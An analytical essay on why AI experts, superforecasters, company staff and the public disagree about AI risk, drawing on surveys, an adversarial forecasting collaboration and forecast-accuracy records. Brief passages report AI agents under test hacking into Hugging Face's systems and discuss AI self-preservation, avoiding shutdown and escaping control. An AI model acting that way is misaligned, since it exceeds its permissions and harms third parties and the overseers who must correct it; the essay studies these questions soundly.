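O'Donovan and colleagues say the results of their survey of 4,260 AI researchers support the idea that those closest to AI are less certain about it. They found a wide range of opinions, but people who disagree with each other can each be certain. If half the researchers were sure AI would be good for the world and the other half were sure it would be bad, their opinions would differ sharply, yet none of them would be uncertain. To test the idea, O'Donovan and colleagues would have needed to ask people how sure they were and compare the answers by how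 directly they worked on AI.

### AI researchers, forecasters and the public

The same survey gives good evidence for the weaker claim. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while an official survey in 2023 found that 57% of the British public thought so. Among researchers, 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, though those based in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

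Most of the gap was about benefits. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Similarly, in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, almost twice the share of the public who did. These researchers recognise the dangers, and they may rate the benefits more highly because they know what AI can do.

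Working for a company made less difference than one might expect. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks, but also slightly more likely to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%). Opinions about training AI on other people's work hardly varied between industry and universities.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts found them more optimistic than the American public, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. But both groups wanted more regulation, so an expert who expects AI to do a lot of good may still be a demanding reviewer of a particular system.

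Outsiders can be more optimistic about AI than insiders. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel in April and May 2026 how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Among superforecasters, who are mostly outsiders to AI, 69.8% expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

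The panel had only about 60 superforecasters, so chance could partly explain why they were more optimistic than the experts, but their gap with the public is much too large to be chance. People evidently don't need a career in AI to be optimistic about it. Perhaps people who enjoy forecasting are comfortable with technology in general, or perhaps the superforecasters found the evidence encouraging. The panel's experts also include economists and policy researchers, so the gap between experts and the public is only partly a gap between insiders and outsiders.

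Although 58.3% of the experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among the public, 66.7% shared that expectation about relationships, as did 50.9% of superforecasters. Someone can also expect AI to be good for the country overall and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### Company leaders and their staff

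The heads of AI companies have stood out mainly for how fast they expect AI to improve. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That August, Elon Musk of xAI endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030.

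People can expect fast progress without expecting a good outcome. Amodei has also warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Such a warning may still help a company raise money, because it implies that the product is extremely powerful, but it does little to reassure anyone about safety.

The panel's industry members made forecasts of AI progress much like those of the other professions on the panel, and did not share their bosses' distinctive outlook. Only about a quarter of them worked for one of five leading AI companies, so this doesn't rule out a difference inside those companies. Self-selection could explain much of the gap between founders and everyone else, since people who expected slow progress would have had less reason to found an AI company.

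In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, which suggests that company leaders are not uniformly too optimistic about their own products. The same month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

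Many of these leaders' employees seem worried. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who had quit in protest or gone public with their concerns by February. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who told Axios afterwards that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers.

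On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Their doubts were about models more powerful than those already released, so they do not directly contradict the companies' verdicts on the released models.

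These reports are the best evidence against the claim that all insiders are too optimistic. Employees have jobs and often shares to lose, so when they call their own product unsafe, they speak against their own interests. But nobody knows how many employees the reports mean by "many". An employee who is content with the company's safety work has little reason to contact a reporter, so news stories will tend to overrepresent worried employees.

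Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Senior employees probably have the most money at stake, so motivated reasoning should make them less concerned than their juniors. If Marks is right, they may be more concerned because they know more about unreleased models, or because the early recruits among them joined out of worry about AI. He was giving his impression of his colleagues, but an anonymous survey that recorded each person's seniority, team and shareholding could show whether he was right and which explanation fits best.

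### Are safety specialists selected for pessimism?

People who think a danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so self-selection should make safety specialists too pessimistic, just as it makes developers too optimistic. If half of a group of students are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried ones and 5% of the others go into safety research, that field will be 80% worried. If 10% of the worried ones and 30% of the others become developers, development will be 75% unworried. The two fields would then have large majorities on opposite sides before anyone in either had learned anything from the work.

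The GM study is consistent with this. Seven of its eight risk researchers were in the sceptical camp, and the exception worked in industry. Four of the seven were molecular biologists at an independent foundation. The other publicly funded molecular biologists favoured GM crops by seven to three. Either the foundation attracted sceptics or the research made them sceptical, but with only four people, all in one place, it is impossible to tell which.

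Departures also affect the mix of views in AI companies and safety research. When a worried employee quits an AI company, the remaining staff look more relaxed as a group. Safety researchers who stop worrying may change fields, leaving their more worried colleagues behind.

A safety specialist's alarm and a developer's confidence may both partly reflect who chose to enter the field, as well as the technology itself. A change of mind is usually more informative, particularly when it goes against the person's interest. If a developer who joined a company as an optimist becomes worried after seeing its test results, self-selection can't explain the worry. The same goes for a safety researcher who started out worried and finds the results reassuring.

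## What divides worried experts from unworried ones?

Self-selection can explain why worried and unworried experts end up in different jobs, but not what they disagree about. They may expect different things to happen. The unworried ones may not know the arguments for worrying. Or both sides may know the same facts and arguments but start from different assumptions about how the world works. More testing could settle a dispute about facts, and a reading list could help people who don't know the arguments, but neither would do much to change a worldview.

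### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about existential risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% answered. Respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

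The experts' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were generally overstated. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The first group also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

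These clusters are only tendencies, and many people held beliefs from both. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that other people exaggerate a danger and still want researchers to work on it.

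The table shows the average ratings by profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
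| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry were within half a point of each other on every statement. Safety researchers differed sharply from both on whether an off switch would work and on how close AGI is, but hardly at all on whether advanced AIs would try to preserve themselves. So at least part of the split looks like an ordinary disagreement about what the technology can do and how soon.

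However, the column for safety researchers probably covers only seven people, since all its averages are multiples of one-seventh. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. In a group of seven, replacing one person could move an average by more than half a point.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some terms from safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being shut down. People less familiar with the term tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

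The gap looks larger for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew the term, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggested that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read safety research, so their concern could have led to their knowledge. A person's job could also explain both the concern and the knowledge. Safety researchers use these terms at work, and their average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement is too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. If all seven knew "scalable oversight", they were roughly a third of the people who did. Leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, which would narrow the gap but not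 close it.

Familiarity with a term is also a poor measure of whether someone knows the argument behind it. About half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, although 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it.

Field did run one test that could have shown cause and effect, by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on people's beliefs. But only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 for each, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading may also be too little to change an expert's mind.

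### Eight weeks of argument

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave much higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters did, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments. To find out, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues began a more demanding test in April 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree.

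The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. All participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

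A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. About as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them, and the group's mean fell slightly even though its median rose.

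The two sides seemed to understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

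The study is strong evidence that hearing the arguments is not enough to make sceptics worried. It is weaker evidence about sceptics in general, because the organisers had picked people who strongly disagreed and most of the sceptics had already spent months on the subject in the tournament. An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence might be easier to persuade.

### Looking for a fact that would settle it

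If the sides disagreed mainly about what will happen in the next few years, they should expect to agree once it has happened. The participants and organisers therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. They collected about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe to be.

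The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant put the chance at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the effect for a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Yael (concerned) and Blake (sceptical). Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

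- If the evaluator finds these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points.
- If it doesn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and Blake would again barely move, so the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

On average, the pair put the chance of a "yes" at about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly 5% less than before. The pair would come closer only if the evaluator found nothing by 2030 and Yael became a little less worried.

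The sceptics could not have expected any crux to move them far. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%.

Some facts would be hard to use because people disagree about what they mean. The participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four saw no connection. Those who found it reassuring argued that AI would have to be fairly controllable to be so useful.

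The estimates were also unstable. Assuming AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 37% with about ten minutes to think. With about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people can make this kind of forecast well. The 5% figure is best treated as a sign that no single question came close to settling the dispute.

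#### What events have settled so far

Events have in effect settled one crux, whether an AI system would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this 20% likely and the concerned group 10%. The list included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's AI in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under the study's rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy would still have to confirm that the AI supplied the key pieces of the proof.

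This result should hardly affect the participants' disagreement, because by their own estimates it should change neither group's view of the risk much. The median sceptic's risk estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

Another crux is harder to resolve: whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 seem to meet the condition about seeking power. Whether the developer's response qualifies depends on whether stopping a test counts as disabling a system or the developer must retire the model. This crux matters more than the mathematics, because the median concerned participant's risk estimate was 30% if the answer was "yes" and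 about 18% if it was "no". A worried reader and an unworried one could easily answer it differently.

### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or make people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave 30%.

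| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Part of the dispute is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

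The similar long-run forecasts are weak evidence that the two sides mostly agree and differ only about dates. At the end of the project, the concerned group's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of outcomes over the same period, it was less than five times as high. So most of the convergence, at least in ratio, came from including milder harms, not from extending the period. Forecasts about the year 3000 also have almost nothing to constrain them, and two groups of 11 people could arrive at 30% and 40% for different reasons.

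### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement came from assumptions that weren't about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so anything that could kill everyone by 2100 would have to happen unusually fast. The concerned group started from the fact that other species often went extinct when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans could live safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

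The groups also differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. Sceptics thought such arguments usually diverge from reality at some step, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group was more willing to follow the reasoning, because nobody could observe the predicted event beforehand.

Estimates of the risk from AI can depend heavily on how someone sets up the problem. Suppose the outcome depends on five independent things, each with a 50% chance of going wrong. The risk is about 3% if all five must go wrong for AI to destroy humanity, but about 97% if all five must go right for humanity to survive. Several sceptics reasoned in the first way, and some of the concerned participants reasoned in the second.

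Readers of the announcement raised good objections to calling this a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI. If so, their general way of thinking doesn't differ from the sceptics', and they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Testing this would require asking the same people about several unrelated disputes. Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to investigate the question later.

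Another reader thought that being worried about AI might itself require theoretical arguments. No AI has ever wiped out humanity, so a sceptic can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history must explain why it would happen. People's reliance on theory might then be a result of their worry about AI rather than its cause. A third reader largely agreed but thought this did little to help the worried group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason to make them.

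The participants learned few new facts about the future of AI in eight weeks, as the report acknowledges, and this could also explain, more simply, why so few changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues argued that people who disagree only about facts should change their minds when they learn new ones. When governments reacted to GPT-4, which was new information, three concerned participants did lower their estimates, as people with an ordinary factual disagreement would. The case for deeper assumptions is therefore plausible but not proven.

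### Whom people trust

A much older theory, now known as the cultural theory of risk, holds that disputes about danger are partly disputes about how people should live. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people worry most about the dangers that threaten, or discredit, their preferred kind of society. On this view, someone who dislikes inequality and big business will readily believe that industry is poisoning the environment, because the belief supports restricting industry, and someone who values free enterprise will tend to doubt it for the same reason.

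Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested the theory in experiments on what they called cultural cognition. For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed Americans an invented scientist's photograph, impressive academic record and book excerpt. They varied only the scientist's position. When the excerpt warned that climate change was dangerous, 88% of people with egalitarian and communal values accepted the scientist as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the excerpt played down the danger, the second group was more likely than the first to accept the scientist as an expert.

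People who judge experts in this way can sincerely believe they follow expert opinion and still never hear anything that challenges their views. Telling them what most experts think may not help, because each side has already decided who counts as an expert.

Similarly, in the adversarial collaboration, each group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would be swayed more if superforecasters became worried.

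Rosenberg and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for this. If people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably seen good evidence. But each group respected people who already agreed with it, and those people may be slow to notice a mistake the whole group shares.

The main criticism of cultural theory is that it explains little. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998) that standard measures of worldview account for only a small part of the variation in perceived risk, usually less than about 10%. Even at 10%, if you knew which half of a worldview scale someone fell in, you would guess correctly about 60% of the time whether they were more worried than average, compared with 50% by chance.

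That only weakly predicts one person's opinion, but it can still matter for a panel, because a majority vote amplifies any leaning that is common in the pool. The measures are also crude, so they may understate the influence of worldview, or overstate it if they include questions that are really about risk. Neither Field nor Rosenberg and colleagues measured these cultural values, so it is unclear whether those values divide AI experts.

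### "Normal technology" and "AI 2027"

Two widely read works from April 2025 show how experts disagree. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes how AI could soon speed up its own development and escape human control. That November, members of both teams jointly wrote in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that the "AI 2027" group expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

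Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the progress in generative AI so far has been invention, while diffusion depends on people and organisations changing their habits. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan gave the example of OpenAI's reasoning models, which fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used on a given day in 2025.

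These figures show that people can ignore a better product, but not that they will keep ignoring it. A company can make a new model the default for everyone overnight. The argument also matters less if the danger comes from what AI does inside the company that builds it, since the technology wouldn't need to spread to cause harm.

The possibility that AI will begin to improve itself is central to the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the same group, calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that any earlier estimate of its limits is irrelevant. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the usual patterns would still hold even if AI did begin to improve itself. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic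 by a factor of about 1.9. A reviewer who shares the group's view could see that as the start of the loop, while one who agrees with Narayanan could see only faster invention.

Neither side expects a compromise to be easy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why there is little middle ground and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. Even so, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*. By December 2026, OpenAI was charging $20 a month for agents that could send email and make purchases, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Whether these agents work well enough to meet his condition is debatable, but they are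 much closer to it than anything on sale when he set it.

A "normal" technology can still do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that, for Narayanan and Kapoor, it is normal for a technology to go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as coal mining and meatpacking did in the United States. A reviewer with this view could reject a product as unsafe, but would probably worry more about accidents and misuse than about a loss of control over AI.

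The two teams agreed on a good deal in their joint article. Kapoor (2025) and his co-authors thought AI's economic impact would be at least comparable to the internet's, but that AI systems might still fail at some routine tasks in 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, so developers can't rely on training alone to make a model safe. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and called for independent audits, more openness from developers, and governments that can track what developers are doing.

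They also agreed that governments should prevent AI from improving itself without outside monitoring, but this doesn't settle what to do when the monitors' results are ambiguous. Someone who expects self-improvement to follow the usual patterns could let the work continue while the monitors gather more evidence, while anyone expecting a sudden jump in capability would have reason to stop the work, because the evidence might come too late.

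## Has any group forecast AI better than the others?

When experts' worldviews lead them to different conclusions, one way to choose between them is to compare the accuracy of their past forecasts. Superforecasters earned their name by forecasting accurately, though mostly on politics and economics. AI has changed enough since 2022 to test how well both superforecasters and domain experts forecast AI itself.

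### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI as well as nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th on a bell curve. Chance could easily explain the difference.

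Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

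The experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress in an earlier contest on AI benchmarks, which Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, and that the superforecasters missed by the most. That contest also included the MATH benchmark, so the two results overlap.

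The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They may have done better on AI less because they understood it than because people who study a technology tend to expect a lot from it.

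Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so combining forecasts helped far more than picking the best group would have.

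### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives an event 8.6% isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, because such events should happen about one time in twelve. Researchers therefore score forecasts and average the scores over many questions. A common choice is the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. For the Olympiad, the experts' 8.6% earns (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% earns about 0.95. Anyone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had fallen short of gold, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005.

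Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she says 0% or 20%, it is 0.10, which is slightly worse.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, also used Brier scores to compare language models with people, testing the models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models of the time appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

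Another way to compare two groups is with a likelihood ratio, the probability one group gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. Multiplying the ratios for the four AI results in the table gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But multiplying assumes that the results were independent, and all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they amount to one result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. Someone who began with no preference between the groups would end up 98% confident in the experts if the results were independent, but 75% confident if they amount to one.

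### Forecasts made since 2025

In August and September 2025, the institute's standing panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median expert estimate of 60%. About 14 months after the survey closed, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, with Anthropic's AI.

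A forecast of 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the experts probably didn't expect a solution so soon. If they thought AI had the same chance of succeeding each year until it did, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months.

The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81%, which produced a Brier score below 0.04, and another quarter gave one below 30%, which produced a score above 0.49. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the panel's early waves, so the choice of individual expert probably mattered more to this forecast than the choice between the two groups.

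#### How long a task can AI do?

Another set of forecasts was nearly out of date before the survey closed. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks and fits a curve relating those times to the model's success rate.

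Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

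That left almost no room for progress in the remaining seven months. If horizons doubled every 210 days, roughly their historical pace, the record would be nearly 7 hours by the end of December. If they doubled every four months, the pace described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it would be nearly 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that progress was still fast but harder to measure. All three groups' forecasts therefore look much too low.

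The forecasts are also too similar to rank. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly depends on how one treats the human completion times, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With that much possible error, a half-hour difference between two forecasts is meaningless. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a forecaster who treats every tenfold increase as the same amount of progress could be misled.

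Being close to the measurements doesn't prevent such mistakes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the horizon at 50% reliability would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when she was working at METR, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. It may be impossible to check that guess. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

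People who worry about AI safety have sometimes expected faster AI progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have produced a model by August with 50% reliability on tasks that take people 8 hours. GPT-5, released that month, had that reliability on tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

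#### The virology test

The worst error in timing was in forecasts about biological risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The institute and a partner organisation, SecureBio, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey.

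### High scores and little help

A good score on a virology test doesn't show that an AI can help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, they attempted three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what percentage of each group would complete all three tasks.

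| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much from AI. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the samples were small, with 30 superforecasters and 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The trial was also a crude measurement, since its success rates correspond to about five people succeeding without AI and four with it. Newer models might help more.

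The same kinds of specialists expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a demanding test, and overestimated how useful it would be to a novice. One plausible reason is that laboratory work depends partly on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Forecasters who expected little from AI in general would have done badly on the first question and well on the second, without necessarily understanding either.

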